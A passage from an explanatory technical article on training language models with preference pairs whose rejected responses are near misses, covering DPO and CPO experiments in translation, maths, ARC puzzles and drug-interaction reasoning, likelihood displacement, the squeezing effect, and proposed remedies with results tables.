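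The researchers took about 2,000 sentences in English and in each of five other languages, which gave roughly 20,000 examples across ten translation directions. Each example had three candidate translations, from a human, GPT-4 and ALMA. Two metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored the candidates without a reference translation. The candidate with the highest average score became the chosen response, and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. Many of the rejected translations were still good and lacked only a detail.

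The loss for Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) is

−log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x)) − log π(y_w|x)

The first term is the DPO loss without the reference model, and the second is the ordinary likelihood loss on the chosen translation. Removing the reference model saves memory and time, and lets the margin compare the two probabilities directly. In an earlier example, DPO's margin was positive even though 398 was still 17 times as probable as 408. CPO's margin there would be −0.28, so the pair would keep more than half of its maximum weight.

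Xu and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant, the first term is an upper bound on the DPO loss with an ideal reference model. But their proof assumes that this model gives the chosen translation a probability of 1, which leaves 0 for the rejected one and makes the DPO loss infinite. The experiments are therefore a better reason to use CPO than the theorem is.

The table gives average scores on standard test sets.

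| Model | KIWI-XXL, from English | XCOMET, from English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA before further training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Likelihood training on chosen translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO with scrambled rejected translations | 83.13 | 92.80 | 82.18 | 88.23 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
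| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |

DPO on the same pairs made ALMA slightly worse, so the near misses were not enough by themselves. The lack of a likelihood term was probably the reason, since adding one to the DPO loss also brought a significant improvement.

The row with scrambled translations comes close to a proper test of near misses. The researchers kept the chosen translations and the loss, but made each rejected translation by randomly deleting and swapping words in the chosen one. For translation from English, this change removed most of the gain on KIWI-XXL and nearly all of it on XCOMET. For translation into English, the difference was smaller than 1.24 points, the gap at which people agree with these metrics about 80% of the time.

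Similar wording is not enough to make a useful near miss. A scrambled copy is often closer in wording to the chosen translation than a rival translation is, but its broken grammar makes it easy to spot, and a competent model would never write it. ALMA wrote some of the natural translations, which may also explain part of their advantage. Leaving them out noticeably reduced the scores for translation from English.

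Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the pairs and to score the results, which could have exaggerated the improvement. As a check, four bilingual speakers rated translations of 400 Chinese sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. CPO raised the average rating from 4.86 to 5.16. Its translation was better for 37.5% of the sentences and worse for 22.2%, so the improvement is real but modest. BLEU, an older metric that counts words shared with a human translation, fell from 31.9 to 27.0 for translation from English. Xu and colleagues discount that result because the human translations were often flawed.

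### Wrong solutions selected by a checker

In mathematics, a developer can collect many solutions and have a program pick out the instructive failures. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* describes a checker that compares each solution with a reference solution and gives it six error scores. Their weighted sum measures how wrong the solution is:

wrongness = 0.25 × answer + 0.20 × logic + 0.15 × (calculation + meaning + missing or redundant steps) + 0.10 × order of steps

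In one problem, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with 10% off and pays with a $20 bill, so his change is $9.20. The rejected solution correctly works out a total of $10.80, but subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20 and answers $8. It gets an error score of 1 for its answer, 0.41 for logic and no more than 0.12 for anything else, and its wrongness is 0.37.

The researchers started with about 600,000 solutions, discarded the empty, flawless and hopeless ones, and formed about 10,000 pairs from the remaining 280,000. The rejected solution in each pair had a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear flaw in its structure or logic. For the baseline, they drew pairs at random from the same pool, labelled them by final answer alone and trained for the same number of steps. All three starting models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The competition problems in MATH are harder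 than the school problems in GSM8K.

| Starting model | MATH, before DPO | MATH, random pairs | MATH, hard negatives | GSM8K, before DPO | GSM8K, random pairs | GSM8K, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| General, fine-tuned on maths | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Maths specialist | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

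Hard negatives beat random pairs in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 3.0 points, and repeated runs had standard deviations of at most 0.7. Both methods used DPO, so the difference must come from how the pairs were chosen and weighted. On MATH, DPO with random pairs made every model worse.

However, the checker also favoured coherent chosen solutions, whereas the chosen solution in a random pair might have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. No run paired the checker's chosen solutions with random rejected ones, so part of the gain may come from better chosen solutions.

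The researchers also gave more weight to pairs with higher wrongness, lower confidence or more surprising text. This probably mattered less, since a pair with twice the average raw weight counted only 1.3 times as much as an average pair.

The rejected solutions may not have been the trained model's own mistakes. According to the paper's description of the experiment, that model sampled the candidates, but according to its discussion, they came from a larger model with 7 billion parameters. If the discussion is right, sampling from the trained model instead might improve the results further.

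### Plausible answers that break the rule

For some tasks, developers can generate as many near misses as they want. In each puzzle of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies the rule to a new input. *DIARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) paired each correct output grid with a plausible grid that breaks the rule.

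They made the wrong grids in three ways. First, they altered the correct grid directly, for example by shifting everything to one side, thickening the objects or changing a few cells at random. Second, they took a program that solves the puzzle, reversed a common step in it and ran it on the same input. If the original program kept the largest object, the reversed one might keep the smallest. Third, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite individual programs to do something close to the opposite.

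DPO started from three models that had already had likelihood training on ARC puzzles. The table compares their scores on the original ARC test after DPO with different kinds of rejected grid.

| Rejected grids | Llama-3.2-3B | Minitron-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 59.38 | 71.25 | 96.25 |
| Cells changed at random | 61.50 | 71.38 | 96.50 |
| Contents shifted | 59.75 | 71.38 | 96.75 |
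| Detail lost or small objects removed | 59.88 | 71.88 | 96.75 |
| Objects thinned, thickened or outlined | 60.75 | 71.88 | 97.00 |
| Program step reversed | 60.25 | 72.38 | 96.75 |
| Program rewritten by GPT-5.4 (400 puzzles) | 59.62 | 72.00 | 97.00 |

Every kind of rejected grid helped a little, but none was best for all three models. The test has 400 puzzles, so a one-point difference is four puzzles. Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.48 points over six benchmarks, but this figure uses the best-scoring kind for each model and benchmark. Any single family of direct alterations gave an average gain of 1.7 to 2.0 points on the five benchmarks where all four families apply. Much of that gain comes from ARCcommunity, a benchmark so small that one puzzle is worth about 2.2 points. Without it, the average gain is 0.8 to 1.3 points.

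Random changes worked about as well as reversed rules, which is some evidence against the idea that the rejected answer should reflect a meaningful misunderstanding. The random changes may work because they resemble the mistakes these models make. In one puzzle, Llama left some regions unfilled, and deleting small regions from a correct grid produces the same kind of error. The researchers did not try absurd grids as rejected answers, or further likelihood training on the same puzzles, so the gain could be a general effect of DPO.

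They did find out where the gain came from. Their system generates several candidate grids, then uses the model's own probabilities to pick one. DPO led to an average of 4.6 more correct answers per benchmark, of which about 2.2 came from generating correct grids that the system had previously missed and 2.4 from picking correct grids that it had previously passed over. Generation improved almost as much as picking, which is the step that training on comparisons might be expected to help.

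### Errors of a chosen type

A developer who knows which kinds of mistake models tend to make on a task can build a set of pairs that contains each kind in a chosen proportion. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, used a task in which a model reads two accounts of the same event and lists the statements on which the accounts agree, those on which they conflict, and those that appear in only one. A rejected list might omit a correct item, add a false one, or replace a correct item with a false one.

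Omissions or additions could change a list's length by about a quarter at most, so a list of eight items could gain or lose two. Replacements leave the length unchanged, so the model can't reject them by counting. Hossain and Karmaker therefore used replacements in about half of all rejected lists. Most of the rest had omissions, except in two tasks. In the task of finding agreements, omissions and additions were equally common. In the task of finding conflicts, 40% of all rejected lists had false additions. Emphasising additions there was sensible, since only about 13% of the conflicts that Qwen-3-8B reported with a plain instruction were correct.

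The researchers took rejected lists from a weak model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, when its errors were suitable. Otherwise they edited the correct list, using material from the same two accounts. For example, they could create a false conflict by inserting two statements that agree.

The table gives Qwen-3-8B's F1 scores, which combine the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found.

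| Training | Agreements | Conflicts | Only in first account | Only in second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the best of three prompts | 40.7 | 22.7 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 18.6 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 39.5 | 74.6 | 77.5 |
| Likelihood training | 60.0 | 50.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |

Even with carefully built pairs, DPO did worse than likelihood training on every task for all four models tested. For three of the four, it scored lower on conflicts than the best prompt did. Qwen-3-8B had scored 18.5 on conflicts with the plain instruction, so DPO seems to have barely changed this ability.

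Hossain and Karmaker suggest that the signal was weak because the two lists in a pair may differ in only a few items. Another likely reason is that DPO appears to have started from general-purpose models that had not learned this task, whereas ALMA and the ARC models had already had likelihood training on theirs. The study has no run with easier rejected lists, so it is evidence about DPO and imitation, but not about how near misses compare with other errors.

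### Edits confined to the final answer

A developer can also start from the mistakes a particular model keeps making. In *MARD*, Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to explain how two drugs interact. The model reads structured facts about both drugs and writes several steps of reasoning. Its final answer gives one of seven families of interaction, a subtype, and the direction (which drug acts on which).

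After likelihood training, the researchers found four recurring mistakes in the model's output. In one case, the model correctly reasoned that voriconazole, an antifungal, blocks the enzyme that breaks down the cancer drug axitinib. This is a metabolism interaction, but the model's final answer was "adverse risk", which describes the possible harm instead of the mechanism.

They built one type of rejected response for each mistake: changing the family to adverse risk, changing the family in another way, changing the subtype, or reversing the direction. The reasoning in both responses was identical, character for character, which is a much closer match than in CLAIR's pairs. Length, style and fluency therefore cannot separate the responses. The shared text also comes before the answer, so its log-probability cancels from the margin. In a further set of pairs, the preferred responses were those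 that stayed consistent when the order of the two drugs changed.

Each pair had a weight ω, which multiplied its DPO loss:

ω = score(y_w) − score(y_l), limited to the range from 0 to 1

A separate model scored the reasoning step by step. It checks, among other things, whether a step agrees with the family and direction of the interaction, which is presumably how two responses with the same reasoning can get different scores. If the chosen response scores 0.9, a rejected response that scores 0.2 gives a weight of 0.7, while one that scores 0.8 gives a weight of 0.1. Riyazat and colleagues say they kept pairs with small differences because the model being trained benefits most from them, but their formula gives those pairs the least weight.

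The table gives validation results. Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over the seven families. Consistency is how often the full answer stays the same, apart from the appropriate reversal of direction, when the order of the drugs is swapped.

| Training | Macro-F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 0.651 | 0.871 |
| DPO without weights | 0.727 | 0.853 |
| DPO with weights | 0.797 | 0.892 |
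| – without changes to adverse risk | 0.776 | 0.878 |
| – without other changes of family | 0.748 | 0.871 |
| – without changes of subtype | 0.781 | 0.880 |
| – without reversed directions | 0.785 | 0.842 |

DPO and the weights each account for about half of the improvement in macro-F1. Leaving out the reversed directions lowered consistency the most, while leaving out the changes between other families most lowered macro-F1, which measures only the family. Each kind of near miss therefore seems to act mainly on the mistake it represents, which is useful for steering a model away from a particular error. The evidence would be stronger with a run that replaced the omitted pairs with easier ones, because leaving out a type may also have reduced the number of training pairs.

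The improvement may almost disappear on unseen test data. Macro-F1 after DPO was 0.533, far below the validation score. The validation examples may have been easier because they came from the same small subsample of drug pairs as the training examples. One table in the paper lists 0.527 as the test score before DPO, which would make the gain less than one point. Elsewhere the paper treats 0.527 as the DPO model's score, which would leave no earlier score for comparison. After DPO, the model still made the mistake that the training targeted, answering "adverse risk" for 29.5% of test pairs, although this was correct for only 14.3%.

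Researchers have also used near misses in speech recognition, where the rejected transcript may differ from the correct one by a similar-sounding word. In education, the near miss can be the chosen response when a developer wants a model to write tempting wrong options for an exam or to make mistakes like a real student's.

### Near misses that are in fact correct

The closer a rejected response is to the correct one, the more likely it is to be correct too, so searching for hard negatives raises the risk of rejecting correct responses. Suppose a checker labels 1,000 solutions as wrong, but 30 of them are right and just have an unusual format. If a developer picks the 100 that most resemble a correct solution, they will probably include most of those 30. This could raise the share of mistaken labels from 3% to nearly 30%.

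The maths checker can have this problem because it compares each solution with a single reference solution. A valid solution that takes a different route can appear to have steps missing or in the wrong order. The stated conditions for a rejected solution do not require a wrong final answer, so a correct solution would qualify if the weighted average of its other five error scores were at least 0.4 and one of its scores for structure or logic were high.

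Answer keys also have gaps. Hossain and Karmaker had a person find every conflict in 100 pairs of accounts, and their automatic key missed 14 of the 182 found. A rejected list could include one of these real conflicts and be marked as containing a false addition. In the drug example, "adverse risk" is the wrong classification of the mechanism, but voriconazole may well make axitinib more dangerous. Training against that answer is reasonable only if the developer wants the model to give the mechanism and not the consequence.

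As with any preference labels, consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones. If the checker always rejects "four hundred and eight" because it expects digits, DPO will make answers written in words less likely everywhere.

Developers can have a second checker, preferably of a different kind, confirm that each near miss is wrong. They can also drop pairs whose scores are almost equal, but this removes some of the hardest near misses along with the mislabelled ones. Tests on code and exact checks of arithmetic largely avoid mislabelling if the checker recognises every acceptable format.

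### Marks of the editing procedure

A procedure for making near misses can create a new shortcut. If a developer makes every rejected answer by subtracting 10 from the correct product, the model can reduce its loss by learning to prefer larger numbers. When the correct product is 408, this preference favours 408 over 398, but it also favours the wrong answer 418 over 408.

*DIARC* may provide an example. Llama scored 60.12 with rewritten programs for 100 puzzles. Its score fell to 59.13 with 200 puzzles, slightly below its starting score, then rose to 59.62 with 400. The other two models' scores also dipped at 200. Yang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.4, whose rewritten programs tended to do one of a few things, such as drawing a box around an object. In a small dataset, these repeated operations could dominate the training signal. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for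 it is thin because the dips amount to between two and four puzzles per model.

*MARD* keeps the reasoning identical within each pair, which removes clues in the wording but not in the answer itself. One of its four edits always puts "adverse risk" in the rejected response, so a model could learn to avoid that label regardless of the drugs. Pairs in which adverse risk is the correct answer counteract this. The trained model overused the label even after DPO, so it had not learned to avoid it altogether.

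A developer can look for such marks by hiding the prompts and training a small classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Nobody can tell whether 408 or 398 is correct without the question, so a classifier that does much better than chance on arithmetic pairs is detecting a mark of the procedure. The test is less clear-cut for translations, because bad grammar is a legitimate reason to reject a response and is visible without the source sentence.

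If the test finds a mark, the developer can introduce errors in both directions, so that rejected products are too high as often as they are too low. It also helps to use several editing methods and to pass the chosen and rejected responses through the same rewriting step. Natural errors have no editing marks, but they can reveal which model wrote them. In the CPO data, the human, GPT-4 and ALMA could each supply either the chosen or the rejected translation, so recognising the author was a less reliable shortcut than if one source had always been chosen.

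## Why similar pairs can lower the probability of the correct output

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while the correct answer becomes less likely. The table shows two possible results of training on the pair with 408 chosen and 398 rejected, at β = 0.1.

| Stage | 408 | 398 | Everything else | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.693 |
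| 408 rises | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.166 | 0.614 |
| 408 falls | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.286 | 0.560 |

In the last row, the model is right half as often as before training, yet its loss is the lowest of the three. The remaining 0.79 of the probability is on answers that appear in no pair, and in arithmetic all of those answers are wrong.

DPO can make the chosen responses less probable even as the loss improves, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse. Displacement is the main objection to near-miss training, because it tends to be worst when the two responses in a pair are similar.

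### When a training step lowers the chosen response

Write g_w for ∇ log π(y_w|x) and g_l for ∇ log π(y_l|x). A small DPO step on a single pair changes the chosen response's log-probability by approximately

step size × β × σ(−margin) × [g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l]

The first product in the brackets is the upward push on the chosen response. The second is how much the push against the rejected response also affects the chosen one.

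If every response had its own logit, the brackets for 408 and 398 would contain 0.485 + 0.465 = 0.95, and the step would raise the probability of 408. In a real network, shared parameters can make g_w · g_l positive, and the chosen response becomes less likely if this product exceeds g_w · g_w. However similar the directions of the two gradients, this can happen only if g_l is longer than g_w. For example, if the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9 and their lengths are 3 for g_w and 4 for g_l, the brackets contain 9 − 10.8 = −1.8, so the chosen response's probability falls. If both lengths are 3, the brackets contain 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, so it rises. A rejected response tends to have the longer gradient when it has more tokens or the model assigns it a lower probability.

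Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, calculated g_w · g_l for a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on test pairs from UltraFeedback. It was positive for 71.4% of them, so pushing down the probability of the rejected response usually pushes down that of the chosen one too. That figure does not measure how often this effect outweighs the direct push upwards on the chosen response. Some of the pairs have almost no important differences. In one, the chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler", and the rejected answer only leaves out that Dan is the protagonist.

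### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Earlier studies attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the likelihood training that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. They used prompts that ask a model whether it would say a given statement, and first trained three models on one-word replies. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one token as the chosen reply and another as the rejected reply, and repeated this with different prompts.

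| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
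| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

The probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space before it, when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but some of it went to the opposite answer when they had similar meanings. After five steps of training OLMo to prefer No to Never, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 on average. Displacement also occurred in models without the likelihood training, though opposite answers gained probability in only one of the six settings.

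The damage was less permanent than the table suggests, because the table gives the largest fall between any two steps and the opposite answers gained mostly at the start. By step 100, the tokens with the largest gains all had the same meaning as the chosen one. OLMo had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, and Llama gave "Sure" a probability 0.86 higher than before DPO. The experiment shows that training on a preference can briefly raise the probability of the opposite answer, but in these runs more training corrected the error.

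### Why the opposite answer can gain

The correct output can become less probable because of how the network's last layer computes logits. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. Every token z has an output vector W_z of the same length (its "unembedding"), and the token's logit is W_z · h. To widen the gap between the chosen token w and the rejected token l, training moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. This changes the logit of every token z in proportion to W_z · (W_w − W_l), including tokens that appear in neither response.

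Suppose the vectors have two entries, one for agreement and one for emphasis. The difference between No and Never is (−2, 0) − (−3, 1) = (1, −1). The table shows the effect of moving h by half of this difference.

| Token | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 0) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | (−3, 1) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (2, 0) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

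"Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving towards agreement. The loss measures only the change in the relative probability of these two answers: "No" was 17 times as probable as "Never" and is now 46 times as probable. The probability of "Yes" has risen to nearly half.

This calculation holds the output vectors fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that if training changed only the output vectors, a chosen token could not lose probability, so the fall must come from changes in h. They also found that, for every pair they tested in the three models, the difference W_w − W_l had a larger component perpendicular to the chosen token's vector than along it, which means unrelated or opposite tokens can gain probability.

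### A similarity score for longer responses

For responses of several tokens, the hidden vectors matter as well. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula has the same structure as the gradient condition, with hidden vectors in place of gradients and the sign reversed. Two identical responses score 0, and training on such a pair with DPO has no effect. The score is positive only if the projection of H_l onto the direction of H_w is longer than H_w.

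CHES simplifies the exact expression, which gives each product of two hidden vectors a weight between −2 and 2, by setting all the weights to 1. Razin and colleagues justify this by noting that, on average, over 69% of the weights were positive. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the products between hidden vectors were also positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one.

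To test the score, the researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES and trained each model separately on five sets of 512 pairs, each taken from a different point in the ranking. Each higher-ranked set caused more displacement than the one below it. Training on the lowest-scoring set made the chosen responses more probable, while training on the highest-scoring set made them much less probable.

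Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of the final hidden vectors. Two responses with nearly the same wording may therefore have a low CHES score and cause little displacement.

### How refusal training made models refuse less

Displacement caused more serious damage in an experiment on safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each model, they sampled two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests, and had a judge model label each response as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type.

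DPO reduced refusals when it was intended to increase them. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on unseen prompts.

In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of one refusal to favour another, much as preferring No to Never lowers the probability of one way of disagreeing. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-adjusted CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, also reduced refusals. The researchers found no displacement when they used human-labelled responses from other models, in which a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal.

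The researchers then kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest adjusted scores. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the refusal rate more than adding a likelihood term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more.

Two details of the set-up affect how far the result generalises. The filtered data was 5% of the training set, which by the paper's numbers is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32. The much shorter training run could explain why the filtered data did no harm, but not why refusals increased. Training on 18 randomly chosen pairs would have tested this explanation. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, the highest that gave stable training on the original pairs and five times the default in the original DPO work. A lower rate might have done less damage.

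### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland identify another cause of displacement, which does not require the responses to be similar. Lowering a token's log-probability reverses the change that likelihood training would make to the logits. The token's own logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so the most probable alternative gets the largest increase. If that increase is large enough, the alternative gains probability while all the other tokens lose it, including good ones.

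The table shows how one such step, with a step size of 2, affects a token the model almost never writes and one it writes half the time.

| Token | Rare rejected token: before | After | Common rejected token: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.600 | 0.765 | 0.300 | 0.559 |
| Second choice | 0.250 | 0.158 | 0.125 | 0.164 |
| Third choice | 0.149 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.089 |
| Rejected | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.500 | 0.188 |

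The rare token had almost no probability to remove, but the step still moved 0.165 of probability from the other alternatives to the favourite. With the common token, every alternative gained probability. Ren and Sutherland call the pattern seen with the rare token the squeezing effect, and they prove for a simple classifier that the favourite always gains.

When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected token, it boosts the other tokens that could appear in its place. Where both responses continue from the same text, raising the chosen token cancels this boost for the remaining tokens. If 408 is chosen and 398 is rejected, this happens only at the first digit. DPO also lowers the probability of 8 after 39, but the chosen answer doesn't begin with 39, so nothing cancels the side effects there. In a long response, the same is true of nearly every token after the first difference.

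Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, probability fell for both responses in a pair, for rephrasings of them, and for the other texts the researchers tracked. It moved to the tokens the model already ranked highest. The log-probability of the top-ranked token, summed over all positions in the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Such a model becomes more likely to produce the outputs it already favoured, good or bad, and may start repeating itself.

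The squeezing effect is a smaller danger when the rejected response is a near miss that the model often writes, such as 398 with probability 0.35, than when it is an absurd answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, likewise links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates from the chosen ones. If an editing program or another model wrote the near miss, its probability under the model being trained could still be low enough to cause squeezing.

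Ren and Sutherland tested a remedy that seems counterintuitive. They first ran likelihood training on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer rare when DPO began. Before DPO, this model won only 47% of comparisons with a model trained on the chosen responses alone. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. In chat data, where many rejected responses are decent, imitating them does little harm. Likelihood training on 398, however, would teach the model the mistake that DPO is supposed to remove.

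### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct remedy is to add the ordinary likelihood loss on the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

DPO loss − α × log π(y_w|x) / (number of tokens in y_w)

with α = 1 and β = 0.1. Counting the stop as a fourth token, the loss for the multiplication example becomes 0.741 when 408 rises to 0.60 and 0.963 when it falls to 0.20. The better outcome now has the lower loss.

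The researchers started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and sampled 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K. They paired solutions that had the right final answer with solutions that had a wrong one, trained on the pairs, and repeated the process with new samples from the resulting model. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four.

| Training in the first round | GSM8K accuracy |
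|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Likelihood training on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| Likelihood training, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 |
| Likelihood training, then DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 |

All the trained models in the table learned from the same first-round solutions, so the term itself accounted for a gain of more than 11 points. Likelihood training before DPO did not produce the same gain. Without the term, the chosen solutions became less probable during DPO, especially after likelihood training, but with it they became more probable.

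The likelihood term has little effect at first. For a 200-token solution, it adds only a tenth to the DPO gradient that raises the probability of the chosen response. But that gradient shrinks as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, while the likelihood term keeps its full weight. The term therefore matters most late in training, when the DPO loss alone would not stop the probabilities of both responses from falling.

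#### When the term hurts

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that the same term can reduce accuracy. They trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve problems over several turns with a Python interpreter, using a form of DPO adapted to leave out the interpreter's messages.

| Starting point and training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
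| Three epochs of likelihood training | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| – then three rounds of DPO | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| – then DPO with the likelihood term | 81.7 | 49.5 |
| 100 steps of likelihood training | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| – then one round of DPO | 57.8 | 27.9 |
| – then one round of DPO with the likelihood term | 61.0 | 30.1 |

The term helped the model that had hardly learned the task but made the well-trained model less accurate. In the well-trained model's third round, the chosen solutions had an average log-probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it. The rejected solutions averaged −222 with the term and −350 without it, so the term also narrowed the gap between chosen and rejected solutions. The model trained without the term was more accurate even though its chosen solutions were less probable. A maths problem has many correct solutions, so one of them can become far less likely without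 any loss of accuracy. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the term made the model's samples too uniform, leaving later rounds with less to learn from.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier result to the amount of likelihood training on the task. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Pang, Yuan and colleagues also tried likelihood training first and still gained almost 13 points from adding the likelihood term. They used fewer solutions in this first stage, and their learning rate was higher, at 7 × 10⁻⁷ compared with 4 × 10⁻⁷. The learning rate may matter, because in Xiong and colleagues' early experiments a rate of 10⁻⁶ destroyed the model's reasoning within a few steps, while lower rates and fresh samples from the model limited the fall in the chosen solutions' probability.

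### Pushing less hard on the rejected response

*DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f slightly below 1:

loss = −log σ(reward of y_w − f × reward of y_l)

This weakens the downward push. Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that, compared with a step of ordinary DPO, a small step with this loss changes the chosen response's log-probability by an additional amount proportional to (1 − f) × g_w · g_l. With f below 1, the chosen response therefore ends up more probable than under DPO when g_w · g_l is positive, as it is in most UltraFeedback pairs, and less probable when it is negative. In the positive case, the margin is usually smaller than under DPO, and lowering f increases both the gain in probability and the loss of margin.

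In tests with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, values of f close to 1 raised the chosen probability with little loss of margin, and the resulting models did better than DPO-trained models in chat comparisons. The method does not remove the underlying flaw in the loss. In the multiplication example, the loss ranks the good outcome above the bad one only if f is below 0.48, far below the recommended range. A factor near 1 changes the course of training, but developers still have to check the resulting model.

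Researchers were still proposing new losses in 2026. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, uses reward-model scores to adjust how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected response. In Lan's example, the two responses score 0.95 and 0.91, and ordinary DPO would treat the second as simply bad even though it is a good answer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the DPO loss ignoring responses outside the data. It finds that the effect is concentrated on a few outlier tokens and adds a penalty that acts mainly on low-probability tokens. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence used to derive the DPO loss.

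### Removing similar pairs, or using them differently

Filtering by CHES worked well for refusals, but it did not help in a test on general chat. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with several remedies and compared their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Their own method, MixDPO, uses DPO on most pairs, then likelihood training on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with the closest quality ratings.

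| Training | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.73 |
| DPO | 9.37 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 4.25 |
| DPO on 50% of the pairs, selected by CHES | 6.16 |
| DPO on 90% of the pairs, selected by CHES | 8.13 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 |

Both established remedies for displacement did worse than plain DPO. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' remark that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where a prompt has many good answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because another group released the plain DPO model and may have used different settings.

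MixDPO's advantage is also fragile. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, it scored 16.6, below DPO's 20.4. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 8.72 when the researchers swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, and to 6.48 when they used likelihood training for more of the pairs. On the newer Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 3.45, compared with 2.38 for DPO.

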